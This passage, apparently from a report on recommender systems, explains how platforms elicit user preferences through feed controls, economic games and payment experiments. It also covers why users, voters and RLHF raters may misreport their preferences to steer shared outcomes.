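Some platforms now accept requests in plain language. In December 2025 Instagram began showing users the topics it had inferred for their Reels, its feed of short videos, and letting them type in topics they wanted to see more or less often. Threads, which Meta also owns, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026. A user writes a public post that starts with those words and says what she wants more or less of, and her feed changes for three days. The time limit makes the feature better suited to a temporary interest, such as a tournament, than to a lasting preference, such as avoiding celebrity gossip. People may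 also be reluctant to make public requests about their health or marriage.

A user control is useful only if the platform acts on it. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an experiment with more than 20,000 YouTube users. When a user rejected a video through Mozilla's browser extension, the extension sent YouTube a signal that depended on the user's group, or no signal if the user was in the control group.

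| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

"Don't recommend channel" may have worked best partly because it is specific. Someone who presses "Not interested" may dislike the subject or the presenter, or may have already seen the video. But even after people used "Don't recommend channel", more than half of the unwanted recommendations continued. The experiment predates the plain-language controls, which could reduce the ambiguity of signals like "Not interested" by letting people explain what they object to.

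But perhaps few people will use these controls, just as few use the older settings and buttons, so even one that works well could leave most feeds unchanged.

### What the methods assume about people

All these methods need people who are willing to answer. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found in their studies of elicitation interfaces that people don't want to make effort that seems unnecessary. Boutilier and colleagues add that users have to believe their answers are worth giving. A question can have a high calculated value and still annoy a viewer who can't see why the service is asking it. The methods also assume that people have no reason to answer falsely, which is more plausible for someone choosing a film than for a creator describing her own work.

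The respondent must also be well informed. A viewer who has never seen a subtitled film may say she dislikes subtitles when she would stop noticing them after ten minutes. Boutilier's model can allow for random mistakes, but if most people share the same false belief, the system will get their preferences wrong unless its designers know about that belief. The service would learn more by letting the viewer try a subtitled film than by asking her again.

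Finally, most of these calculations treat preferences as fixed. In Boutilier's model, questions reveal the user's utility function but don't change it. In the experiments with bets, however, people chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, which suggests that the form of a question can help determine the answer. A system that asks only for choices can't detect this inconsistency.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that preferences also vary with circumstances. The same person may want upbeat music when exercising and something calmer when studying. A system can ask about each situation, but each one adds more questions. Most of the questions are also hypothetical, so a viewer can say she would choose a documentary without ever having to watch it.

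## What can economic games and real-money choices reveal?

A viewer who tells a streaming service that she would choose a documentary loses nothing if she would really have picked a comedy. She would think harder if the service were going to play only what she named that evening. Economists therefore tie payoffs, usually cash, to participants' answers in their experiments, so that a careless or false answer leaves participants with less of what they want.

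Paying for every answer is expensive, so researchers often pay only some participants or carry out one choice picked at random. Someone who doesn't know whether her choice will count still does best by answering as if it will.

Economists have used payoffs to study how people weigh their own gains against other people's, and how much a service is worth to its users. A platform might want to know both.

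### Four games

*Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (Camerer and Fehr, 2004) defines social preferences as how people rank different divisions of material payoffs between themselves and others. Researchers usually measure these preferences with simple games between anonymous strangers. The amounts below are typical examples.

In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say.

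In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, the two divide the money as proposed. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing.

In the trust game, an investor has $10 and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends everything, the trustee has $30 and could return $15, which would leave both better off. But a selfish trustee would keep the $30, and an investor who expects that will send nothing.

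In the public goods game, four players each have $10 and decide how much to put into a shared pot. Every dollar in the pot pays each player 50 cents, so a dollar contributed produces $2 for the group but returns only 50 cents to the contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20. If one player keeps her $10 while the other three contribute theirs, she ends up with $25 and they end up with $15 each.

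| Game | Prediction if players care only about their own money | What people usually do | What researchers use it to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give nothing | Most give something, but hardly anyone gives more than half | Generosity |
| Ultimatum | Offer almost nothing, and accept any positive offer | Offer 40–50%, and often reject low offers | Fairness, and willingness to pay to punish unfairness |
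| Trust | Send nothing, return nothing | Send about half, and return roughly the amount sent | Trust and trustworthiness |
| Public goods | Contribute nothing | Contribute at first, then less as the game repeats | Willingness to cooperate if others do |

The ultimatum results stay much the same when the stakes rise. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) compiles nine experiments with 875 offers. Of these offers, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. In one of the experiments, Indonesian participants divided a sum worth three months' income, and 57% of the offers were still between 40% and 50%.

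### Putting a number on fairness

Fehr and Schmidt explain such results with a model of inequity aversion, which means that people dislike getting less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike getting more. With two players, a person's utility is

U = own money − α × (shortfall) − β × (advantage)

The shortfall is how much less she gets than the other player, and the advantage is how much more she gets. At least one of the two is always zero. α (alpha) measures how much she minds being behind, and β (beta) how much she minds being ahead. The model assumes that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α.

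A responder's decisions reveal her α within limits. Suppose she rejects $2 out of $10 but accepts $3. If she had accepted $2, the proposer would have had $8, a gap of $6:

U = 2 − 6α

Rejecting gives both players nothing, so her utility would be zero. She rejected the offer, so 2 − 6α must be below zero, and α must be above 1/3. With an offer of $3 the gap is $4:

U = 3 − 4α

She accepted this, so α must be below 3/4. If it is 0.5, for example, the first offer is worth −1 to her and the second +1. A further offer of $2.50 would narrow the range, because she would accept it only if α were 0.5 or less.

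The calculation assumes that she rejected $2 because of the gap. She may instead have been angry with the proposer for trying to exploit her. According to SIUE's *Behavioral game theory*, a university lecture page, responders accept any offer when they know that the proposer isn't human, which suggests that intentions matter. Fehr and Schmidt agree, but left intentions out to keep their model simple enough for games with many players. Part of what they call inequity aversion could therefore be resentment.

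Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a different account in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. They report that participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences. The two accounts predict different choices when a player can take either $4 for each player or $4 for herself and $7 for the other. She should choose the equal split if she dislikes being behind at all, and the unequal one if she wants people to do well. Rejections in the ultimatum game can't settle which account is right, because a rejection reduces the gap by making both players poorer, and both accounts can explain it once they allow for a wish to punish unfairness.

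### Generosity and fear of rejection

A proposer who offers $4 may be generous, or may expect the responder to reject anything less. To see how far fear alone can go, take the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed after looking at the ultimatum experiments. In it, 30% accept anything, 30% insist on a quarter of the money, 30% insist on a third, and 10% insist on four-ninths. A proposer who cares only about money would compare these offers:

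| Offer out of $10 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 30% | $3.00 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $4.50 |
| $3.34 | 90% | $5.99 |
| $4.45 | 100% | $5.55 |
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |

She earns most by giving away a third of the money, although she doesn't care about the responder at all.

The dictator game removes the threat of rejection. If the same person offers $4 as a proposer in the ultimatum game but gives only $1 as a dictator, we can reasonably estimate that $3 of her offer came from fear of rejection.

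People give less as dictators, but many still give something. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something less than half, and 20% gave half. Their model can't explain the middle group. Each dollar a dictator gives costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so it is worth giving if 2β is more than 1. That condition is the same for every dollar up to an equal split, so someone with a β above 0.5 should give half and anyone with a lower β should give nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the failure and suggest that people mind large advantages disproportionately more than small ones.

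The trust game needs a similar comparison. An investor may send $5 because she trusts the trustee, likes taking risks, or is happy to let a stranger have $15. A version in which the trustee can't return anything would show how much people send out of generosity.

### When the rules hide the preference

People with the same preferences can behave selfishly under one set of rules and generously under another. In the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. When players could pay to punish those who contributed little, about 80% contributed everything they had.

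Their model explains this without assuming that the second group was nicer. Someone who dislikes inequality is willing to contribute if others do, but hates being exploited by a player who keeps his money. One selfish player can therefore lead the other three to contribute nothing. If punishment is possible, a fair-minded player can use it to make holding back unprofitable, so even selfish players contribute. Contributing nothing is weak evidence of selfishness, because the player may simply expect others to be selfish.

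Competition can hide social preferences completely. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers made competing offers to one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically all the money. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this should happen however much the players dislike being worse off (α) or better off (β) than others. A proposer can't make the outcome fair by bidding low, because someone else will outbid her, so she may as well compete. An observer of this market could not tell whether the proposers cared about fairness.

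Fehr and Schmidt also checked whether preferences inferred from ultimatum games would carry over to the public goods game with punishment. The inferred mix of preferences implied that about 61% of randomly formed groups of four could sustain full cooperation. The observed 80% is higher, but the prediction is still closer than one that assumes everyone is selfish. They describe the check as rough, and it compares different groups of people. As a stricter test, they suggested estimating each person's α and β in one game and using them to predict what the same person does in another.

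### Getting people to name an honest price

If a researcher asks someone the lowest price she would accept for a mug and then pays her that price, she has a reason to exaggerate. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes this reason. It works as follows:

1. The owner names the lowest price she would accept.
2. The researcher draws a buying price at random.
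3. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells and receives the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the mug.

The price she names determines whether she sells the mug, but not how much she gets for it. Suppose the mug is worth $10 to her, and every price from $0 to $20 is equally likely to be drawn. She considers asking for $14 instead of $10.

| Price drawn | If she asks $10 | If she asks $14 |
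|---|---|---|
| Below $10 | Keeps the mug | Keeps the mug |
| $10 to $14 | Sells, for an average gain of $2 | Keeps the mug and gains nothing |
| Above $14 | Sells at the drawn price | Sells at the same drawn price |

Exaggerating matters only in the middle row, where she misses a sale she would have liked. That happens 4 times out of 20, so exaggerating costs her 0.2 × $2 = $0.40 on average. Asking $6 is just as bad, because she would sometimes sell for an average of $2 less than the mug is worth to her. Honesty is her best strategy whatever she expects the price to be, so the procedure is incentive-compatible.

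But the penalty for a small error is tiny. With this range of prices, an error of e dollars costs e² ÷ 40 on average, so someone who is off by $2 loses only 10 cents on average. She has a reason to be honest but little reason to work out whether the mug is worth $9 or $11 to her.

### What people want for giving up an online service

Researchers can use the same approach to put a price on free services. They offer to pay people to go without a service for a while, and check that those who accept stop using it.

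Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers did this online with about 80,000 people. Each participant only had to say whether they would give up a service for a stated payment, which is a simpler question than Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's procedure requires. The payment varied from person to person. If half of those offered $48 accept, $48 is the median amount users require to give up the service, even though nobody has named a price.

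MIT Sloan's *Calculating economic well-being in the Information Age* (2019) reports these median payments:

| What users would give up | For how long | Median payment wanted |
|---|---|---|
| All search engines | One year | $17,530 |
| Email | One year | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | One year | $3,648 |
| Facebook (US users) | One month | $40–50 |
| Facebook (Dutch users) | One month | €97 |

Some choices were hypothetical. For others, the researchers paid people only if they went without the service. They can enforce this for Facebook, but it would be hard to keep someone away from every search engine for a year. The Facebook figures are therefore more reliable than the figure for search, which may show little more than that people value search a great deal. The researchers describe their estimates as fairly coarse, and the experiment excluded people who didn't use the internet, about 11% of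 Americans at the time.

Other researchers also found large values with real payments. In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) held three auctions in which the winners were paid to deactivate Facebook for up to a year. The average user wanted more than $1,000 for a full year, while twelve months at the median of $48 comes to only $576. A few people who wanted very large sums could have raised the average above the median, and a year away may be more than twelve times as unpleasant as a month.

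It matters even more whether people are asked what they would pay to keep a service or what they would accept to give it up. When the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein surveyed Facebook users, the median user would pay $5 a month to keep the service but wanted $64 to give it up for a month. People often demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it, and some may resent being asked to pay for a service that has always been free. Neither answer is obviously the true value of Facebook.

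These payments also measure only what a person would lose by leaving while everyone else stays. Many of the students who wanted money to quit TikTok alone would have paid for everyone to quit. Someone who can't stop scrolling may also want a high payment for reasons largely unrelated to how much the app benefits her.

### Is it the preference or the experiment?

Payoffs give people a reason to be honest, but participants may still respond to the experiment itself. The economist John List tested this in 2007 by changing the dictator's options. In the standard version, about 71% of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, only 35% gave anything. When they could take up to $5, only 10% gave, and more than 40% took the full amount. Rufus Pollock, in his research notes *experimental games*, writes that the effect was to reduce transfers to almost zero.

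In List's experiment, the share of dictators who chose to do nothing rose from 29% to about 45% when they could also take $1. If dictators simply ranked the possible divisions of money, that share should not have risen, because a new option can only draw people away from the old ones. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that what an option means depends on the alternatives. Giving nothing looks quite decent, rather than mean, once it is no longer the worst thing a dictator can do.

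Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, argue that people mostly pursue their own interests as long as they can appear fair, to themselves as well as to others. They base this cynical conclusion on related experiments in which people gave less when nobody relevant could observe them and when expectations of fairness were lower. *Norms Make Preferences Social* offers a milder explanation, that participants bring social norms into the laboratory and differ in how strongly they respond to them.

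More than half of the dictators who could take everything in List's experiment voluntarily left the other player with something, so the results don't prove that generosity is an illusion. A preference for following norms may also be real, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants one number that applies in every situation, because a person's behaviour will change when the norm does.

People may also misunderstand the task. In 2014 Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave participants a card they could exchange for $2, and asked them to name a selling price under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The card was worth $2 to everyone, so the best answer was $2. Only about one participant in six named a price close to that. Many seemed to think they would receive the price they asked for, as in an ordinary sale, where asking for more makes sense.

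If people make this mistake with a card, a high price for a mug could reflect the same confusion rather than affection for the mug. Practice helps, and Cason and Plott's participants did better when they tried again after seeing a result. Researchers can also start with an object of known value to find out who understands the procedure. Or they can avoid the problem by asking yes-or-no questions, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues did. Someone deciding whether to give up Facebook for $40 doesn't need to understand a random draw, but researchers learn only whether her price is above or below $40.

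But clear instructions can't give people a preference they don't have. The Las Vegas gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other did so even with their own money at stake.

### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Economic games are of little use to a platform unless they predict behaviour outside the games. *Variability in repeated economic games* reports a review by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez, who found an average correlation of 0.14 between people's decisions in games and their social behaviour in the field. A correlation of that size explains about 2% of the variation in behaviour. They also had the same people play several games and then face everyday situations that called for social preferences, and found a correlation of 0.03.

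Part of the reason may be that individuals don't play consistently. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people played the same games twice. The correlation between the two sets of decisions was about 0.6 after six weeks and 0.36 after four months. Psychologists would not accept a personality test with correlations this low for judging individuals.

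Inconsistency can't fully explain why games correlate with behaviour in the field at just 0.14. If decisions in a game correlate with themselves at only 0.36, then under standard test theory they can correlate with anything else at no more than √0.36 = 0.6. That limit is lower if the field behaviour is also erratic, as a single decision about whether to donate probably is. But even if the field behaviour were as unreliable as the game decisions, the limit would be 0.36, well above 0.14.

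Binder and colleagues got better results by matching each game to questions about the same kind of behaviour. They combined 22 studies, in which 1,843 people had both played games and described what they do in real life. People who said they often helped others gave more in the dictator game, with a correlation of 0.27. But people who said they punished unfair behaviour were no more likely to do so in the public goods game. People may describe themselves as more helpful than they are, so a correlation with self-reports is weaker evidence than a correlation with observed behaviour would be.

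The best defence of the games is that they can describe groups even when they describe individuals badly, because individual inconsistencies partly cancel out in an average. When researchers ran the games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, the results differed widely between societies and often resembled how people there dealt with each other in everyday life. Binder and colleagues also cite research linking how people play to whether they choose to work in health care and public services.

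### What a platform could do with this

A platform could use real-money choices to compare whole versions of its feed. It could randomly assign users to one of two ranking systems for a few months, then offer to pay each of them to stay away for the next month. If users of the new system want more money to leave, that is some evidence that it makes the feed more valuable to them, and this measure wouldn't depend on how long they scroll. Such experiments can be very large. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* describes one that used Facebook's own survey system to ask 39,717 users in 13 countries about ten services, including how much money they would want to leave Facebook for a month.

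The result would still be ambiguous, because a more compulsive feed could also raise the amount users would ask for to leave. The platform could check this by asking some users how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for themselves and everyone they know to leave, and by offering other users a free way to limit their use.

Games could help with questions about fairness between people. Stray and colleagues note that even film and music services have to consider how to share attention fairly among artists. A music service could let listeners choose between a playlist that best fits their tastes and one that fits slightly less well but gives more plays to little-known musicians, and then play the one they picked. This would be a dictator game with attention instead of money. The average choice might be a useful guide to how much listeners as a group would give up, though it would be hard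 to predict from one listener's choice what she would do next month. List's results also suggest that adding a third playlist could change what listeners choose.

Neither approach helps much in deciding which video to show next. A minute-long video may be worth about a cent to a viewer. If the platform drew prices between 0 and 2 cents, overstating that value by half would cost her about a sixteenth of a cent on average, which is too little to make a careful answer worth the effort. The platform would also have to withhold the video if she accepted money to give it up, and she might find it elsewhere. Pricing single items is more practical when people already buy them one at a time, as they do with songs. But real payoffs don't make people's opinions independent, since the displayed ratings still influenced bids for songs when people were spending real money.

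Stating an honest price is a user's best strategy only if her answer has no consequences beyond the sale. If she suspects that the platform will use her answer to set a subscription fee, she has a reason to understate how much she values the platform.

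## Do users misreport their preferences to steer what they are shown?

A click can also affect what the platform recommends later. Someone curious about one celebrity story may skip it because she expects that opening it would lead the platform to show her many more.

Suppose the story is worth 1 to her, and the platform is about to fill her next 50 slots with either local news or celebrity stories. She would enjoy 30 of the local stories but only 10 of the celebrity ones. Each story she enjoys is worth 1, so a celebrity feed would leave her 20 worse off. If opening the story makes that feed 10 percentage points more likely, her expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the story is worth. She should open it only if the click raises the chance by less than 5 points.

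In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) explain that developers commonly assume a person's reaction to a recommendation depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm behind it. If that assumption is wrong, users may skip stories they want to read to influence what the algorithm shows them later.

### A game between a platform and its users

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model the problem as a game with three stages:

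1. The platform commits to a rule that turns a user's viewing record into recommendations, and the user learns the rule.
2. The user sees a mix of content and decides what to watch. Engineers call this period the cold start, because the platform has no record of her yet.
3. The platform applies its rule and recommends one kind of content from then on.

In a model by Haupt and colleagues, a user gets 1 for watching something she likes, −1 for watching something she dislikes, and 0 for skipping. The platform wants exactly what its users want, so its greed can't explain any harm that results. Haupt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some users will still stop choosing what to watch based simply on what they like, provided they care enough about later recommendations.

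People with minority tastes have the most reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60% of new users are sports fans, 40% are opera fans, and both groups enjoy comedy. The first video is a comedy, and later recommendations are worth 2 to a user if they match her taste and nothing if they don't. If everyone watches the comedy, the platform can't tell the two groups apart, and its best guess for each user is sports. But if opera fans skip the comedy, even though they would enjoy it, the platform can recognise them.

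| Opera fan's choice | Value of the comedy | Value of later recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1 | 0 (sports) | 1 |
| Skip | 0 | 2 (opera) | 2 |

When other opera fans skip the comedy, each opera fan does best by skipping it too, while sports fans can safely watch it. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it leads the platform to conclude wrongly that opera fans dislike comedy.

In the example that Haupt and colleagues analyse, minority users watch everything in their own category, including videos they don't like, while majority users just watch what they enjoy. The data therefore make the minority look more stereotypical than it is.

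Such exaggeration can also hurt other members of the group. If most opera fans avoid comedy and sit through bad opera, a fan who watches only what she likes looks less like an opera fan to the platform. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups of users, each member would do at least as well if the others in her group stopped exaggerating. In their example, users would be almost as well off if the platform gave everyone mainstream content instead of personalising.

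They propose three remedies. The platform could assume that the minority is larger than it appears in the data. If it assumed that 60% of users were opera fans, it would recommend opera to anyone who had watched only the comedy. Opera fans could then watch the comedy and still get opera recommendations, but sports fans who had watched only the comedy would get them too.

The platform could instead promise to ignore what people do with certain popular content, which Haupt and colleagues call an automatic incognito mode. Opera fans could then enjoy the comedy if they believed the promise, but the platform would lose what it had learned from their skipping it. The last remedy is to show new users videos that are both enjoyable and good at revealing differences in taste. Few videos are both, because a user's enjoyment of something everyone enjoys reveals little about that user's taste.

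Users in the model know the platform's rule exactly, whereas real users have to guess it. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23, and about 60% said they tried to influence their feeds. One respondent watched videos in the "correct" category to the end, even uninteresting ones, and skipped those in the "wrong" categories. When asked about a private mode that recorded nothing, 28 said they would watch different things. Nine of those 28 mentioned content they liked but didn't want clogging their feeds. The sample was small and older than TikTok's usual audience, so these figures are only a rough guide.

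### An experiment with a music player

Because people may describe their own habits inaccurately, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* and observed how people used it. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657.

The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, one group was told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another was told that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and a third was told nothing new. The music player chose songs at random throughout, so only people's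 beliefs about the algorithm differed.

| Change in the average participant's behaviour | Songs liked or disliked | Skips within five seconds | Clicks on other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Hearing that likes matter, compared with hearing nothing | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hearing that listening time matters, compared with hearing nothing | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |

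People told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4. Those who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, apparently because they were sorting through the music to train the algorithm instead of enjoying it. There was weaker evidence that people varied their listening times more when they thought listening time mattered, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

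Participants may simply have been trying to please the researchers, but this doesn't easily explain why the listening-time group pressed "like" less often, since its instructions didn't mention likes. It also doesn't explain the extra clicks on controls that nobody had mentioned.

If people used likes to improve their own recommendations, information about likes should have had the largest effect on participants who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this. Participants may have brought habits from Spotify, or they may have wanted to help the researchers learn their tastes even without a reward. The extra likes could also have been sincere. The experiment is good evidence that people respond differently to the same songs when they hold different beliefs about the algorithm, but it doesn't measure how many likes were insincere.

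In a survey after one study, some participants described misreporting their preferences. One said they hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get recommendations for similar bands. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked because they didn't want a feed full of the same artist. Others used private browsing, or kept separate accounts so that links from friends wouldn't affect their recommendations.

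About 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour on real platforms in this way, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These percentages are imprecise. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

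The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song was a sensible instruction about what to play next, but a false report of the listener's opinion of the song. A service could safely use it to choose more punk for that listener, but not to decide whether the song is any good. This raises a problem for Haupt and colleagues, who argue that a platform can take likes and "see less" buttons at face value because users can press them without giving up anything they would enjoy watching.

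Tests of new algorithms can mislead a platform when users try to steer what they are shown. Cen and colleagues point out that if likes increase under a new algorithm, users may prefer its suggestions, or they may find them worse and be pressing the like button to change them.

### Is this behaviour rare or common?

Boutilier and colleagues expect any strategic behaviour by users to be fairly limited. They doubt that people think through how a whole recommender system will respond to them, and they expect that most people who try to influence it do so to help creators they like.

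The disagreement is partly about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues use it to mean anticipating how other agents will act or react. Suppose a listener plays a song she doesn't much like in order to get more by the same artist. She is just planning ahead if she thinks the algorithm is fixed or works in her interest. Her behaviour becomes strategic if she thinks the service is pushing its own choice of music and tries to stop it. By this definition, most of the behaviour in the music experiment would count as planning. The two views can both be right if many users adapt to the algorithm but few try to work against it.

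Either way, the platform records a like for a song that the listener didn't like, but the remedy depends on why she did it. Boutilier and colleagues expect better two-way communication to make such workarounds less necessary. A listener who is trying to help the algorithm would probably welcome a clearer way to tell it what she wants, but one who distrusts the platform may not use it.

The music experiment can't show how much all this distorts real data, because participants spent only ten minutes with an unfamiliar player. To measure it, a platform could tell a random group of users which signals count, tell another group that nothing they do this week will affect their recommendations, and compare both with everyone else. The effect probably depends on how much people have to gain. In the music experiment, the prospect of recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7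 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for infrequent users.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

A user needs patience to train a recommender, because she has to turn down something she would enjoy now. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much. In this model, users first commit to a way of behaving, and the algorithm then responds by trying to maximise engagement. This order is the reverse of that in Haupt and colleagues' game. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user decides reflectively whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long she stays.

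Suppose a listener wants calm music while she works, and each calm recommendation is worth 5 to her. The service keeps suggesting a singer whose songs distract her. Each of these recommendations is worth only 4 to her but keeps her listening twice as long. Most other users prefer the singer, so the service will continue until the listener shows that her preferences are different.

Let γ (gamma) be the weight she gives to each recommendation relative to the one before it. If she always accepts the singer, the total value to her is

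4 + 4γ + 4γ² + … = 4/(1 − γ)

If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and calm music from then on:

0 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. Here it has to be more than 5. In general,

Horizon needed = value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

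She would need a horizon of 10 if the singer were worth 4.5, but only 1.25 if the singer were worth 1. The closer the tempting item is in value to the better one, the longer the horizon she needs, although she also loses less each time she accepts it. If her horizon is too short, she keeps accepting the singer and the service never learns what she wants.

Suppose the service adds a "not for me" button, and the effort of pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5. Without the button, she has to refuse the singer every time, because accepting makes her look like a fan. The button lets her show that she isn't a fan and still accept some of the songs. The service gets twice as much engagement from the singer as from calm music, so it will switch to calm music as long as she accepts the singer less than half the time. Her first step is then worth almost 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of zero, and the horizon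 she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

In Shirali's model, the button stops helping if pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 2 or more. It also helps only if the service acts on it, and in Mozilla's experiment YouTube mostly failed to act on "Not interested". Shirali's result is theoretical, and it assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves.

### When one result has to suit everyone

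The listener is trying to change only her own recommendations. A trending list or an average star rating is the same for everyone, so users with different preferences may also misreport them to move the shared result toward what they each want.

Suppose three housemates are choosing a film. Each ranks a thriller, a comedy and a documentary, giving 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. This rule is called a Borda count. If there is a tie, they watch the shorter film, which is the comedy. Two of them prefer the thriller, then the comedy, then the documentary. The third, Maya, prefers the comedy, then the thriller, then the documentary.

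| | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya is honest | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 0 | Thriller |
| Maya puts the thriller last | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1 | Comedy |

Maya gets the comedy by pretending to prefer a documentary she doesn't want to see. Counting only first choices would prevent this, but in a larger group, someone whose favourite has no chance of winning would then do better to vote for her second choice.

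In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the rule can't remove the problem altogether. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance, provided that each option can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one voter always gets her way, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

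If any one of these conditions is dropped, people may have no reason to lie. With only two options, nobody gains by lying in a majority vote. Honesty was also the best strategy when the office set its thermostat to the middle request, because each worker had an ideal temperature and liked other temperatures less the further they were from it. That rules out some rankings, such as preferring both 19 and 23 degrees to 21. The housemates could also draw one ballot at random and watch that person's favourite. Nobody would gain by lying, but they might watch a film that two of them dislike.

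Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers other kinds of ballot, including star ratings. Suppose a restaurant has an average of 4.0 from nine ratings, and a tenth diner thinks it deserves 3. An honest rating would lower the average to 3.9. If she gives it 1 star instead, the average falls to 3.7, which is closer to 3.

The theorem doesn't show how often voters gain by lying, or whether they know enough to do it. Maya, for example, had to predict how her housemates would vote. On a site with thousands of ratings per item, one person can hardly change the result, but an organised group can.

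### People who rate language models

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Since millions of people may use the same model, raters who disagree are in a similar position to the housemates.

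Whether people who rate a model's answers have a reason to lie depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A contractor who applies a company's guidelines gains little from misreporting, so carelessness is probably the bigger risk. Someone who represents the public may care a great deal how the model answers questions about abortion or immigration, and so may have a reason to misreport.

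A company could avoid raters who have a stake in the results by relying on contractors. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the contractors are unrepresentative, their pooled answers don't reflect society's preferences. Using the public's ratings instead makes quality harder to control. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible with ordinary anonymous users.

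Maya's trick can work in RLHF too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research by Siththaranjan and colleagues on raters who differ in ways the training data don't record. Pooling these raters' comparisons works like a Borda count, and raters can have an incentive to misreport. For example, a rater who wants blunt answers and fears that cautious ones will win could rank cautious answers below evasive ones, even though she likes evasive answers less.

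One defence is to use a rule that is harder to manipulate, such as choosing any option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. The thriller would beat the comedy by two votes to one. It would also beat the documentary by two to one, even after Maya's false ballot, so her lie would achieve nothing. But sometimes no option beats all the others, and whatever rule then decides the winner can give voters a new reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also suggests collecting more information from raters, such as the context of each judgement.

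*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version allows her to gain up to a small limit, ε (epsilon).

Suppose 1,000 raters each say how blunt a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company uses the average. One rater can move the result by at most 0.01, so her possible gain is tiny and the method easily meets the weaker standard. But 100 raters acting together can move it by up to 1 point. The standard doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one rater changing her answers at a time.

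If the company used the middle answer, as the office did with its thermostat, even an organised group wouldn't gain by exaggerating. But this works because bluntness is a single scale. Raters choosing between whole answers that differ in tone, length and political slant may rank them in any order, so the theorem applies again.

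## Why do content creators overstate how relevant their content is?

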